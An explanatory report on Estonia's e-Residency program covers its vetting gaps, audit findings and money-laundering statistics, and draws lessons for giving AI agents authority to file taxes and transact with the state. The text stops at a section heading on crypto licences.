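# Lessons from digital residency programs for letting AI agents transact directly with the state

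## What digital residency gives its users, and what an AI agent would need

Digital residency is a digital identity that a country issues to people who live elsewhere. Holders can log in to government services, sign documents and run a company from abroad, but they gain no right to live in the country. The best-known program is e-Residency, which Estonia opened in December 2014.

The program is relevant to AI agents because they pose a similar problem. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and uses other systems to complete a task someone gave it, and people have begun to use agents to deal with the tax office for them. Estonia has spent twelve years serving users its officials rarely meet, and it has already run into some of the problems agents will bring and tried some fixes.

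### How e-Residency began

Estonia needed little new infrastructure for the program. *Estonian e-Residency* (Kotka, Vargas Alvarez del Castillo and Korjus, 2015) traces it to systems that Estonia had built for its own residents. The paper is an insiders' account, as Taavi Kotka was then the government's chief information officer and Kaspar Korjus ran the program. The oldest of these systems is the personal code, or isikukood, the unique number under which Estonian registers file a person. It dates from 1990, before independence, when dissident movements used it to register the native population against Soviet wishes. X-Road, the software through which government databases exchange records, followed in 2001. Estonia then introduced an ID card with a chip that gives access to the services built on X-Road.

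Kotka and two other officials, Siim Sikkut and Ruth Annus, proposed offering all this to foreigners under the slogan "10 million e-Estonians", and the Estonian Development Fund backed the idea through a competition. E-residents receive a personal code and a card much like a resident's. The card lets them log in to state services, sign contracts, check other people's signatures, encrypt files, and form and manage an Estonian company and file its taxes.

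Estonian e-residency does not grant citizenship, tax residency or the right to enter Estonia or the European Union, and the card is not a travel document. It does not include a bank account either, as e-Residency (2026) told applicants in a live question-and-answer session. Estonian banks want a personal visit, so many founders use online payment firms. The application costs €150, and registering a private limited company costs another €265. A company whose board is abroad must also pay €200 to €400 a year for a local contact person. After a background check, the applicant collects the card in person and gives fingerprints.

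### How large it has become

By 22 September 2026, e-Residency had more than 144,000 e-residents, who had founded more than 44,000 companies. The number of e-residents is about 1.4% of the ten million in the slogan, but company creation is still growing. In *Estonia’s e‑Residency programme sees record growth in business creation*, Liang (2026) reported more than 4,200 new companies by mid-September, a pace that would exceed the 2025 total of 5,556.

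The number of e-residents overstates current use because a card lasts only five years. e-Residency's *Estonian e-residents generated a record €125 million of state revenue in 2025* (2026) reports 135,000 e-residents at the turn of the year but only about 63,000 valid cards, so fewer than half had a card that still worked. The program hopes to drop the card and enrol people by phone. Biometric Update's *Estonia e-Residency generates €125M in 2025* (2026) reports that critics of the plan expect new identity risks.

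The program's main argument for itself is the revenue it brings the state. E-residents and their companies contributed €124.9 million in 2025, 87% more than the year before, while public spending was €10 million. Of the revenue, €66 million was income tax (mostly on dividends), €54.5 million was labour taxes and €4.3 million was state fees. The total since launch has reached €418 million, according to a later count by e-Residency.

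Some of the 2025 jump in Estonia's e-residency revenue may not last. Estonian World's *Estonia’s e-residency posts record revenues* calls the gain concentrated and partly a matter of timing. A rise in income tax at the start of 2025 led companies to pay out unusually large dividends, and January and February alone brought in about €29 million, according to The Baltic Times' *E-residents of Estonia contributed twice the expected revenue to the state* (2025). But the other ten months still brought in about €96 million, while an 87% rise implies roughly €67 million for all of 2024, so timing explains part of the jump but not most of it. A weightier caveat seems to be that the official model counts the taxes of every company that an e-resident founded, or joined within 90 days of its formation, and makes no deduction for founders who would have come to Estonia anyway.

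E-residents now found one in five new Estonian companies. That makes the program a large business for a country of Estonia's size, and it also creates considerable opportunity for misuse.

### Keys, certificates and registers

An e-resident's card relies on a matched pair of very long numbers, a private key that stays inside the chip and a public key that is open to everyone. Anyone can use the public key to check that somebody used the private key, but it isn't feasible to work out the private key from the public one.

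A public key does not identify its owner, so a trusted issuer signs a certificate, an electronic statement that the key belongs to a particular person. On an Estonian card, the certificate contains the holder's name and personal code.

At login, the service sends the card a fresh random number. The holder types a PIN, the chip signs the number with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. This process, called authentication, shows that the user controls a credential already issued. Signing a document works in much the same way, with a second key pair and a second PIN. Software reduces the document to a short string called a hash, which changes if any character of the document changes, and the chip signs the hash. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature, so the check fails if someone altered the document after signing.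 The Estonian card produces qualified electronic signatures, the highest grade, which EU law treats as equal to handwritten ones.

The personal code only identifies the person a record concerns. It is not secret, so knowing someone's code does not prove that you are that person. That proof requires the private key. Kotka and colleagues' description of the code as "just as valid as a person's signature" online conflates identification with proof.

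The business register is the state's official list of companies, and it records who sits on each board and may therefore act for the company. The data exchange layer is the shared infrastructure through which one government system requests records from another. Estonia's is called X-tee and runs on X-Road software. It lets the tax board look up a company's board members without asking the company for a printout.

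A valid signature proves only that someone or something used the private key, not who used it. While the cardholder kept the card and PIN, officials could assume, barring theft, that the cardholder had signed. When an agent works through its owner's login, that assumption can be wrong without any theft, because the owner has fully consented to the agent using the key.

### Three ways to let an agent act

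*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the Estonian Information System Authority's project page for a €1 million program that runs to April 2028, gives a definition of an agent similar to the one above. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. How much the state needs to know about the agent depends on how the principal lets it act.

In the most limited arrangement, the agent only drafts. It reads documents, works out figures and fills in a form, and the principal logs in, checks the form and files it. Ordinary software has done this for years. *Automated tax declaration is live in Estonia* (Seminck, 2024) describes how the investment app Lightyear sends a customer's gains and dividends to the tax board to pre-fill the yearly return, which the customer then approves there. The state needs nothing new for this. Its one risk is that the principal approves the form without reading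 it, which is not unique to AI.

The situation is different when the agent works inside its principal's login, and there is already a real example. Stefano Amorelli, an Italian software engineer, became an e-resident and then moved to Estonia, as e-Residency's *The local e-resident* recounts. In March 2026 he demonstrated Claude Code, an agent from the American company Anthropic that writes and runs commands on a computer, making tax payments through the Estonian Tax and Customs Board and the bank LHV without any human using either institution's interface.

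Amorelli's open-source *Estonia AI Kit* shows how an agent can deal with the tax board and where it still needs a human. The February 2026 version could not reach the tax board and ran on invented data. According to its documentation, a real connection would need authorisation through X-Road, which links institutions and is not open to every developer who asks. By May the tax tool worked, because Amorelli had switched from the institutional route to the login that people use. The tool displays a QR code, which the owner scans with Smart-ID, a phone app that holds keys much as the card does. The agent then has a session at the tax board for about half an hour. A second tool does the same at LHV and can make payments. The documentation warns that the tools "authenticate as you".

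So the demonstration holds up, within limits. The agent navigated both services without a person at the screen, but someone had to open the session with a phone, and would have to do so again when it expired. The documented tax tool also doesn't cover VAT. It handles only the TSD, a monthly declaration of income and social tax that more than 105,000 companies submit, according to Cybernetica, the firm that maintains the system.

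The Estonian Tax and Customs Board tells users on its login page not to give their PINs to anyone. Amorelli's method literally follows that rule because the PIN never leaves the owner's phone, but the agent still gets access to whatever the PIN protects until the session ends. The tax board sees a login by the owner and has no easy way to tell that software is reading the pages.

The remaining arrangement gives the agent its own authority. The agent would identify itself as an agent, name its principal, and show what the principal allows it to do. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan along these lines, and the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* describes agents with "limited and controllable powers" instead of access to everything their owner may do. A bill would let people register an agent code for this.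 The Information System Authority wants services to separate three permissions that a login session does not distinguish: retrieving information, taking an action such as submitting a form, and giving an approval or signature.

Owners may see little reason to register an agent, because letting it use their own login already works and is free. Most of the benefit of registration goes to the receiving system, the government system that accepts a filing and decides whether to act on it, because it can identify who or what is filing. The owner gets a limit on possible losses, since an agent that may only file a VAT return cannot also empty the bank account or sign away the company. People tend to value that protection only after something has gone wrong, so a state that wants agents to identify themselves will probably have to make registration about as easy as scanning a QR code.

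### A running example: one VAT return

Marta, a hypothetical e-resident living in Lisbon, is the only shareholder and only board member of an Estonian design company. The company bills Estonian clients €5,000 a month, or €60,000 a year. This is above the €40,000 of Estonian turnover at which registration for value-added tax (VAT) becomes compulsory, so the company must charge VAT at 24%. In this example, the company owes no tax in Portugal.

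A VAT-registered company adds the tax to its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its own purchases, and sends the state the difference. That month, Marta's company charged €1,200 in VAT on its sales and paid €240 in VAT on €1,000 of software and equipment, so it owes €960. The return is due on the 20th of the following month, as the accounting firm Wisor explains to foreign clients on its *Accounting Services* page. The company files it online. The European Commission's *Mind the Gap Report* (2025) found that 98% of Estonian tax returns are filed electronically, against an EU average of 75%.

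Marta tells an agent to prepare and file the return every month. Suppose the agent works through her login, as Amorelli's does. The state could check something at each of these steps.

1. The agent opens the books. Marta's company keeps them in e-Financials, the state's own bookkeeping service, for which iseppo, in *e-arveldaja MCP Server*, publishes an unofficial connector for AI assistants. The owner creates an access token in the settings and lists the internet addresses that may use it. The service can check the token and the address. Owners whose address keeps changing can allow every address, and then whoever has the token file has the books.

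2. The agent works out the figures. Neither the tax board nor any other authority is watching at this point, and errors can be quiet ones. For some hours in July 2026 a faulty version of the same connector booked incoming payments as outgoing. A client's payment of €6,200 would have left Marta's recorded bank balance €12,400 too low, and no alarm would have gone off, because the two sides of the ledger still agreed.

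3. The agent enters the tax board's online service. That service accepts both the e-resident's card and Smart-ID, among the logins that the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *For foreigners* page sets out. It can check that the certificate is valid and that Marta's key answered. It could also ask whether a person or a program is on the line, which today it has no standard way of finding out.

4. The tax board establishes for whom the visitor may act. The business register lists Marta as a board member, so the system lets her session file for the company. With an agent that had its own authority, a further question would come in here: did Marta allow this agent to file this kind of return, and does that permission still stand?

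5. The tax board's system requests records from other registers through the data exchange layer. The system at the other end can check which institution is asking and whether the law entitles it to that record. It learns nothing about the agent whose visit set off the request.

6. The agent submits the return. The receiving system can test the arithmetic, compare €960 with earlier months, and compare the €1,200 with what Marta's clients claim back. It could also hold an unusual return until Marta confirms it on her phone.

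7. The agent pays. Companies can pay inside the tax board's service by card or through a bank link, and the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Payment of taxes* page names LHV among the banks. The check on the payer falls to the bank here. The state learns only that money arrived, and for which debt.

8. Someone looks back. If the return turns out wrong in March, the tax board needs to know who filed it and under what authority, and Marta needs a way to stop the agent before April's return. With a borrowed login the record shows that Marta filed it herself.

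## Checking the applicant: assurance levels and background checks

The tax board can treat a filing as Marta's only because Estonian officials checked her before giving her a card. That check covers several questions that people often treat as one.

Identity proofing checks whether the applicant is a real person, is the person in the passport, and does not already hold an e-resident identity under another name. Vetting, or a background check, examines criminal records, business bans and sanctions lists to decide whether the state should accept that person as an e-resident. Authentication checks at each later login whether the same person is using the card.

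Identity proofing checks who an applicant is, and vetting checks whether they should be accepted, so a convicted fraudster with a genuine passport passes proofing but ought to fail vetting. Authentication checks that the person using a digital identity is its holder, and a thief who has an honest applicant's card and PIN can defeat it. Most criticism of e-Residency has concerned vetting, but the official assurance levels that governments assign to digital identities cover only proofing and authentication.

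### How the EU and the United States grade an identity

EU law calls these grades assurance levels. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015) defines three of them.

| | Low | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofing | The applicant presumably holds genuine identity evidence, and a reliable source knows that the identity exists | The issuer verifies the evidence and guards against lost, stolen or expired documents | Also a comparison of the applicant's face or another physical feature with a reliable source |
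| Credential | At least one factor | Two factors of different kinds | Also protection against copying, tampering and use by others |
| Delivery | Presumably reaches only the intended person | Presumably reaches only the owner's hands | Activation confirms that the owner received it |
| Login | Resists attackers of slightly more than basic ability | A fresh proof each time, which resists moderately able attackers | Resists highly able attackers |

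A factor is something the person has, knows or is, such as a card, a PIN or a fingerprint. The issuer can skip a new identity check if the applicant already holds a credential of the same level or has passed an equivalent check. An identity must meet every requirement of a level to qualify for it, so strong cryptography cannot make up for a careless passport check.

The American system has three separate scales, for identity proofing, authentication and federation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63-4. In federation, one system logs the user in and passes the result to another, as when a website lets people sign in with an account they hold elsewhere.

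NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines three levels of identity proofing. At level 1, the applicant presents one piece of evidence, and the provider checks the details against a reliable source. The applicant can show that the evidence is theirs without a face comparison, by returning a code sent to a verified address. Level 2 requires more evidence, such as two strong documents, or one that carries a digital signature the provider can verify. Applicants can complete both levels from home. Level 3 requires them to go to a site where a trained agent attends, either in person or by video through a kiosk the provider controls. The provider also keeps a biometric sample so it can later confirm that the same person is collecting the login device.

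On the authentication scale, level 1 accepts a single factor and level 2 requires two. Level 3 requires a login that resists phishing and uses a key that cannot leave its hardware. On the federation scale, level 1 requires a signed message from the system that logged the user in. Level 2 adds stronger protection against forged or diverted messages, and level 3 also requires the user to prove control of a key directly to the receiving service.

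Separate scales let a service combine a strong login with light proofing, which suits a site that needs to recognise returning users but doesn't need their legal names. The single EU grade is easier for a receiving system to act on, since "high" covers everything from the passport check to the login. But neither system has a grade for vetting. The EU regulation comes closest in its rules for people who act for a company, which require that no authoritative source has a record of a status barring the person from doing so. This rule works only if somebody checks the right source, which nobody in Estonia did for several years.

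### From application to card

Applicants start online with the Police and Border Guard Board, which decides who becomes an e-resident. They upload a recent photo and a colour scan of a passport or EU identity card. E-Residency tells them to keep that document valid for at least two more months, because they must bring it when they collect their e-resident card.

*Effectiveness of the e-Residency programme* (2020), an audit by Estonia's National Audit Office, describes how the state then uses data to vet applicants. The police examine the applicant's identity and any earlier ties to Estonia, look for criminal offences and signs of money laundering, and may ask the applicant further questions. Meanwhile, the Tax and Customs Board automatically searches its own records for tax debts, late returns, Estonian business bans and links to Estonian companies. Tax officials review the matches where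 necessary. They can advise refusal, or approval on a condition such as paying off a debt, but the police make the decision.

Until 2018, if the tax board did not reply by the deadline, the police treated its silence as approval and the application went through. The police could not see whether tax officials had looked at it, though the tax board maintained that its check had worked all along. A new agreement that year shortened the deadline from three working days to one and changed the police system to show whether the tax board had replied. Treating silence as approval is a mistake software designers know well, and anyone who connects agents to government systems could easily repeat it.

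e-Residency's listed grounds for refusal include a ban on economic activity and doubt about the applicant's identity. The police may also refuse applicants to whom Estonia could refuse a visa, or whose plans do not serve the program's legal purpose of promoting Estonia's economy, science, education or culture. The review usually takes up to 30 days, and the card takes another two to five weeks to reach the pickup location, according to e-Residency.

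The applicant then goes to one of more than 50 locations, shows the document, gives fingerprints and collects the card. Anita Preinvalts of the police explains in Biometric Update's *Estonia tenders contract for contactless biometrics enrollment app for e-Residency* that the visit lets officials check that the person who receives the digital ID is the one who applied for it. This is normally the only time an official sees the applicant. It takes place after the vetting and serves only for identity proofing.

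### Replacing the visit with a phone

Estonia wants to replace the visit with a phone app, and the Latvian software company X Infotech won the contract for it in January 2026. Biometric Update's *Estonia awards contract for e-Residency remote biometrics capturing tech to X Infotech* puts the contract's value at up to €3 million over 48 months. The app is supposed to check the identity document, photograph the applicant and capture fingerprints in a single service. e-Residency plans to introduce it in 2027 for applications and renewals, and Biometric Update reports that the government is drafting the necessary law.

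Nothing has changed for applicants yet. The police will first pilot the app with people who still collect their cards in person, and will end the visits only if the app proves reliable. According to e-Residency, background checks will continue after that, and the police could still interview an applicant by video or at an Estonian mission abroad. Liina Vahtras, who ran the program when it announced the contract, expected a cardless system to raise company formation by at least 20% and bring in another €3–9 million a year in tax. The extra tax would be at most about 7% of what the program brought in during 2025, so the change makes sense only if it adds little risk.

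The added risk depends largely on who controls the device. At a pickup location, officials can see the fingers on the scanner. Applicants using their own phones may feed them a recorded or generated video in place of a live face. NIST therefore tells providers who verify people by live video to guard against injected and altered media, and it reserves its top proofing level for sites and kiosks under the provider's control. The EU's high level requires a comparison of physical features but not a visit, so the same phone enrolment could qualify as high in Europe and reach only level 2 in the United States.

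AI agents matter even before anyone gives them an identity, because one agent can fill in a thousand applications in an afternoon. NIST accepts codes sent by post partly because they provide "reasonable deterrence against scaled, high-volume attacks". A visit to an embassy deters such attacks more strongly, since an agent can't go there and each identity requires a trip by someone with the matching face and fingerprints. Once the visit disappears, the app's ability to detect fakes will have to provide all of that protection.

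### What the 2020 audit found

The National Audit Office studied the program's first five years, from December 2014 to December 2019. In that time 65,254 people applied and 63,142 received a digital ID. The police refused 301 applicants, about 0.5%, nearly two-thirds of them as threats to public order or security. Another 1,066 applications failed because the applicants did not fix serious defects.

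The auditors assumed that nobody with a criminal penalty or business ban still in force should have become an e-resident, and they compared lists to see whether anyone had. Using Estonia's criminal records, they found that nobody the police admitted had a current Estonian penalty at the time of application, and they confirmed cases in which the police had turned down people who did. But most e-residents have never been to Estonia, so they are less likely to have a criminal record there than elsewhere.

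The auditors therefore also sent an inquiry to the Finnish criminal register. Finns were the largest group of applicants, and Finland shares data with Estonia better than most countries do. They found that 48 Finnish e-residents had been under a criminal penalty in Finland when they applied. Twelve had prison sentences of four months to 12 years, and the other 36 had suspended sentences. The offences included fraud, drunk driving, attempted murder, rape and sexual abuse of a child. About a fifth of the penalties were for economic crimes.

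The 48 people with a penalty in force were just over 1% of the 4,188 Finns with a digital ID. The police had refused only 301 people from all countries and on all grounds, and a single inquiry to one friendly neighbour found 48 more they might have refused. If the same share held for all e-residents, about 720 would have had a penalty in force somewhere, though this is a rough guess because Finns may not be typical. The police would not have refused all 48, because they consider the type of offence, such as whether it was drunk driving or fraud. The auditors claimed only that some of the 48 would not have received the status.

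The missed business bans, which forbid a person to sit on a company's board, are more embarrassing for the state. Finland is the only other country whose bans Estonia recognises, and Estonian agencies have been able to look them up through X-Road since 2009. But the police did not check applicants against them until April 2019, because nobody had built the query. Nine people became e-residents while under a Finnish ban. Two of them sat on the boards of Estonian companies, and one of the two had joined the board while banned. Another eleven people were banned in Finland after becoming e-residents. None of the eleven lost their digital ID, and five were board members of Estonian companies during the ban.

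The checks failed for two different reasons. Estonia had data on business bans but did not use it, which simple software could fix. The obstacle to checking criminal records was legal. The EU's system for exchanging them mainly serves criminal proceedings, while issuing a digital ID is an administrative matter. Finland had refused to answer when the Estonian police used the system to ask about e-residents. The police also may not consult the Schengen visa database for e-residency, although grounds for refusing a visa are also grounds for refusing a digital ID.

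The auditors suggested asking applicants more often to prove they have a clean record. The police agreed that this would help, but noted that a certificate from one country does not cover convictions in another, and that an electronic copy is easy to forge. Requiring everyone to post originals would take longer than the 30 days the law allows for a decision, so the police wanted to ask only higher-risk applicants. The head of the police also raised the more drastic option of offering e-residency only in countries that cooperate with Estonia on justice and security.

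Ott Vatter, then managing director of the program, answered in an open letter from e-Residency. Vatter welcomed the finding that the program made a profit, but objected that some of the information on vetting was out of date and that many of the problems had been solved or were being solved. Vatter argued that people with bad intentions can also enter Estonia physically through the open Schengen area, and that no one can keep all of them out of a group of 70,000.

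Vatter was partly right. The check on Finnish business bans at the application stage had been running for more than a year when the audit came out. But the police still could not run mass checks on people who already had the card, and three e-residents had kept theirs after being convicted in Estonia. The police planned to automate these checks by the end of 2021 and did so in the summer of 2022. The Schengen comparison is also weaker than it looks, because officials who decide on visas can consult the database that is closed to those who decide on e-residency.

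All of these cases concern vetting. The auditors found the 48 Finns by matching e-residents against lists of convicted people, which worked because the Finns had used their real identities. This method cannot detect an impostor, so the audit does not show how many people held an e-resident identity that was not theirs. It therefore gives little reason for comfort or alarm about the plan to move identity proofing to a phone.

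### Countries that do not share records

Two years later, evaluators from MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's committee on money laundering, reached similar conclusions after visiting Estonia in spring 2022. *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (MONEYVAL, 2022) notes that the Estonian authorities had themselves identified, among other risks, that Estonia could not get reliable information on applicants from outside the EU or effectively prosecute them later. The Finnish case suggests that applicants from inside the EU can pose similar problems. The evaluators also concluded from meetings with the officials involved that the state "did not always do meaningful due diligence" to the required standard.

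The example that drew the most attention was two e-residents from North Korea, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world. They lived in the EU, according to *Council of Europe report strongly criticizes Estonian e-residency program*, an article by ERR News, part of Estonia's public broadcaster. As of January 2022 there was also one Korean-founded information technology company, which Estonia removed from the register before it began operating. Iranian e-residents had founded 132 companies, 25 of them active. The authorities told MONEYVAL that they screened applicants against the UN's lists of sanctioned persons. But this screening catches only people whose names are on a list, and North Korea publishes no criminal records that could fill the gap, so Estonia had little means of finding out whether the two e-residents were honest.

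An applicant's home country sometimes stops sharing the information used in background checks. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian share of Estonian e-residency applications rose from about 10% to 25%, the Estonian newspaper Postimees reported. On 8 March the interior ministry restricted new e-residency for Russians and Belarusians. The police promised to look more closely at people from both countries who already had cards, but Anita Sokolova, a police expert, admitted that the security situation had hampered cooperation with Russian and Belarusian authorities. The police relied instead on the data they had, such as people's digital footprints.

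In January 2023 the program's risk manager, Oscar Õun, told ERR News that checks had improved. The police had an additional analyst and a new application form that asked more about applicants' backgrounds and intentions. They were giving preference to applicants from cooperating countries, and the government was preparing a law to limit access from high-risk ones. Õun also cited the rise in the share of applications rejected, from 2% in 2018 to 8% in 2022.

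The rise in rejections shows that the police had become stricter, but not necessarily better at spotting unsuitable applicants. The 2% for 2018 is close to the audit's five-year total for refusals and defective applications combined, so the later 8% may also include people who failed to complete the form. 2022 was also the year Estonia turned away Russians and Belarusians as a group. Refusing people by nationality is an honest response to missing records, but it also excludes every decent applicant from those countries.

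### When others rely on the check

A digital ID can do more harm when people treat it as proof of something nobody checked. MONEYVAL found that some Estonian company service providers, firms that set up and administer companies for clients, expected customers to become e-residents and then skipped their own verification of anyone who had the card because they took it as proof of good character. Notaries, estate agents and similar businesses were mostly more careful and considered the country where the customer lived.

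Palau, a Pacific island country, also sells a digital residency card, and holders reportedly use it to pass identity checks at crypto exchanges. A digital resident by definition lives somewhere else, so an exchange that treats the card as proof of residence records the wrong country. Exchanges ask where customers live in order to apply the sanctions and laws of that place, so even a genuine card can defeat the purpose of the check.

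e-Residency looks better next to the alternative within Estonia. Foreigners can also found an Estonian company through a notary without any e-resident card, and in early 2023 they made up about half of the foreign entrepreneurs there, by Õun's estimate. They go through no comparable background check. In a summary of its audit, *Foreigners with a valid criminal penalty and business ban have become e-Residents* (2020), the National Audit Office adds that the business register sometimes spelled the same foreigner's name in several ways, so officials could not easily tell which companies belonged to one person. People with an electronic identity do not have this problem, since each has a single personal code. That is a real success for proofing. Even if the state has learned little about an e-resident's past, it can connect everything that the person does in Estonia from then on.

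### What a state can check about an agent

If Marta's agent files her VAT return through her login, the tax board sees a credential that officials issued after a police check, a passport inspection and a visit. Those checks cover Marta and her card but not the agent, so the assurance level cannot indicate whether the software will enter €960 or €9,600.

If a state extended the same checks to agents, it could certainly verify the principal's identity, because it already has. It may also be able to verify the operator, the firm that runs the agent as a service. The EU regulation has rules for verifying the identity of companies and other legal persons, and at the high assurance level the issuer must check the company's name, legal form and unique identifier against an authoritative source. That would give the tax board someone to contact if one provider's agents began to send in thousands of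 bad returns. But there isn't always a separate operator. If Marta runs an open-source tool such as Amorelli's on her own laptop, she is both principal and operator.

Checking the program is harder. Each person has one body, one face and one date of birth, so it makes sense to issue one personal code per person. A program can run as one copy or as ten thousand, and no copy is the original. The state could give the agent a key in tamper-resistant hardware, and the EU's high assurance level already requires protection against duplicating the credential. This would guarantee that there is only one such key, but it would not show how many copies of the software were sending it requests or whether the owner had replaced the software since registration.

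A hash of the program file reveals any change to it, so it can identify a fixed program more exactly than a passport photo identifies a person, provided the machine can reliably report what it is running. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it reads that month, and the model behind it, which often runs on another company's servers. Its ordinary software can change quickly too. The faulty bookkeeping connector of July 2026 was in use for only some hours, so an inspection in June would have found a tool that worked.

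A tester can run an agent on a thousand old VAT returns and count the mistakes, whereas nobody can test how often a human applicant would commit fraud. A state could therefore learn more about how an agent is likely to behave than the Estonian police can learn about an applicant from a country that shares no records. The result applies only to the version and setup tested, so it expires at the next significant update. Testing also reveals little about whether the owner will deliberately instruct the agent to cheat, so the state would still have to vet the owner.

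Estonia's plan seems to start from the same place. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the agent code bill on 12 November 2026. Vahtras, the former head of e-Residency, presented it as minister. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, stresses that the proposal does not make agents legal persons. In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) writes that it would extend Estonia's existing identity and delegation systems to agents that act for users. The identity that officials have checked would still be the human's.

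The EU regulation on assurance levels contains a useful precedent. A person whose credential is linked to a company's may delegate the use of that link, but "the delegating natural person shall remain accountable". The regulation allows delegation only to another natural person, not to software, but the principle of accountability does not depend on who or what receives the task.

The company service providers' mistake could easily happen again with agent codes. A system that receives a registered code alongside a high-assurance principal may treat the agent as approved, when the state has only recorded whose agent it is. To avoid this, the register could have a separate field showing whether anyone has tested the agent, which version they tested and when. When that field is empty, as it would be for most agents at first, the tax board should check the return as carefully as one from an unknown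 accountant.

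## Forming companies online: misuse and the rules that followed

About 73% of e-residency applicants give running a company as their main reason for applying, according to the Estonian Ministry of Finance's *The Estonian national risk assessment report in the field of money laundering* (2025), which covers 2020 to 2024. A company can hold a VAT number and a bank account in its own name, and its owners are generally not liable for its debts. These features are useful to legitimate businesses and also to people moving stolen money. Launderers clearly prefer the private limited company (OÜ) to other Estonian legal forms, and it is also the easiest to form online.

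### Registering a company from abroad

A founder with an e-resident's card logs in to the e-Business Register, the state's online portal, and proposes a name, which the portal checks against those already taken. The founder then enters an address, a field of activity, the share capital, the shareholders, the board and the beneficial owners, who are the people who ultimately own or control the company. The founders and board members sign the documents with their cards, and someone pays the state fee. A court registrar decides whether to register the company, usually within a few working days and often by the next working day.

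The law has few other requirements. Since 2023 the share capital can be as low as one cent and board members can live in any country. The company does not need an Estonian bank account. About 87% of new legal entities register through the portal, and the rest go through a notary. Foreigners without an Estonian digital identity must use a notary, but they can send a representative with a power of attorney instead of going in person.

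Many foreigners use a company service provider. Some of these firms collect the founder's details on their own websites and submit them through the register's programming interface, which accepts data directly from other computer systems. The client still has to sign. Software has been filling in Estonian formation papers this way for years, so an AI agent would not make that step much faster.

The automatic checks cover what a computer can look up, such as whether a name is available and a signature is valid. Nobody verifies the beneficial owners. At the end of 2024, about 5% of private and public limited companies had not declared any, and the Estonian Ministry of Finance admits that Estonia has never punished anyone for declaring false ones. The maximum fine for a person is €2,400. A false entry in the business register itself is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but the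 public sees both sets of data on the same page and cannot tell them apart.

### How often e-residents' companies appear in laundering statistics

Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) receives reports of suspicious activity from banks, crypto firms, foreign authorities and others, and passes the serious ones to investigators. For the risk assessment, officials grouped the companies that were on the register on 30 April 2023 by the people connected with them, then counted how often each group appeared in FIU and tax board files between 2020 and 2024.

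| Companies connected with | Appeared in FIU reports | Needed a tax check, yearly average | Checks that raised the tax due | Violators that broke VAT-number rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of a valid e-resident card | 2.3% | 1.4% | 25% | 49% |
| Other non-residents | 3.1% | 2% | 45% | 31% |
| Estonian residents only | 1.0% | 1.5% | 63% | 24% |

On these numbers, e-residents' companies attract suspicion more than twice as often as purely Estonian ones, and somewhat less often than those of other foreigners. But the assessment also contains a much higher figure. Of the 43,000 Estonian companies that have ever had an e-resident among their people, roughly 2,500, or 5.8%, have appeared in an FIU report at least once.

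The 5.8% includes companies whose e-resident has since lost the card or let it expire, while the 2.3% covers only those whose e-resident still had a valid card on one day in 2023. The lower figure therefore leaves out fraudsters whose cards the police had already cancelled. The other groups in the table were not filtered this way, so the comparison probably makes e-residents look a little better than they are. There is no equivalent of the higher figure for other foreigners, so it can't be used to tell whether e-residents are worse.

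In the tax columns, few checks on e-residents' companies end in a higher tax bill. This is weak evidence of compliance, because many of these companies do no business in Estonia and would owe no tax there anyway. About half of their violations concern the rule on VAT numbers.

Most of the misuse occurs abroad. E-residents or companies connected with them were involved in 23.4% of the substantive money-laundering reports that foreign authorities sent to Estonia. Companies with a current e-resident make up about 6% of all legal entities on the register, or about 12% if one counts every company that e-residents have ever been part of. Some excess is to be expected, because foreigners' companies come to the attention of foreign authorities more often than local businesses do, but this excess is large.

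Few of these cases reach Estonian courts. Of 66 criminal cases with a laundering element that the police handled in the five years, five involved an e-resident or an e-resident's company, as did one of 31 final judgments. These low numbers are a poor measure of how many e-residents broke the law. When the victims, suspects and bank accounts are all in other countries, the evidence is too, and Estonian prosecutors generally leave the case to the country where the crime took place.

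The trend in misuse looks better. Foreign police inquiries about e-residents and their companies rose to 159 in 2022 and fell to 88 in 2024. The fall may be somewhat overstated, because officers have been able to enter inquiries retrospectively since June 2023 and may not have caught up. The police cancelled 227 e-resident cards after follow-up checks in 2024, up from 29 in 2020, and the increase is largely because they automated those checks. The Estonian Ministry of Finance rates the program's remaining money-laundering risk as medium.

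### What the companies were for

The largest cases are VAT frauds. A business with a valid VAT number can buy goods from another EU country without paying VAT to the seller, so it owes the state all the VAT it charges when it sells them at home. In a missing-trader fraud, the company keeps this tax and disappears. Another company further down the chain may then claim a refund of VAT that the state never received.

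In one such case, the suspects set up companies in 15 EU countries and sold electronics worth more than €1.48 billion through online shops. They abandoned the companies before the tax came due, causing an estimated loss of €297 million. Thirteen e-residents were involved in eleven Estonian companies that had no real business and helped move the money. In another case, still under investigation, a network that had been trading in electronics turned to protective masks in 2020. The suspected loss is up to €195 million. Two Estonian companies took part, and one had an e-resident on its board.

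These cases show that a low rate of misuse can still cause large losses. Thirteen people out of more than 100,000 belonged to a scheme that cost European treasuries more than twice what the whole program earned Estonia in 2025.

In 2022 the FIU described how companies are typically prepared for misuse. A company service provider forms an Estonian company and applies for its VAT number before a foreigner takes over the shares and the board seat. The company then moves money between accounts abroad while declaring little or nothing in Estonia. The founder recorded in the register has left before these transfers begin. A check on founders alone is therefore easy to get around, and would be just as easy to avoid if the founder were an agent's principal who sold the company a week later.

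Other schemes do not need willing foreigners. In one, criminals used what appear to be stolen identities to form numerous companies in the names of Estonian citizens, again through a company service provider, and opened accounts for the companies to collect the proceeds of fraud. Some people also knowingly lend their names. Estonian law does not recognise nominee directors, who sit on a board on someone else's instructions, but some service providers have offered them and even advertised the service.

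### The crypto licences

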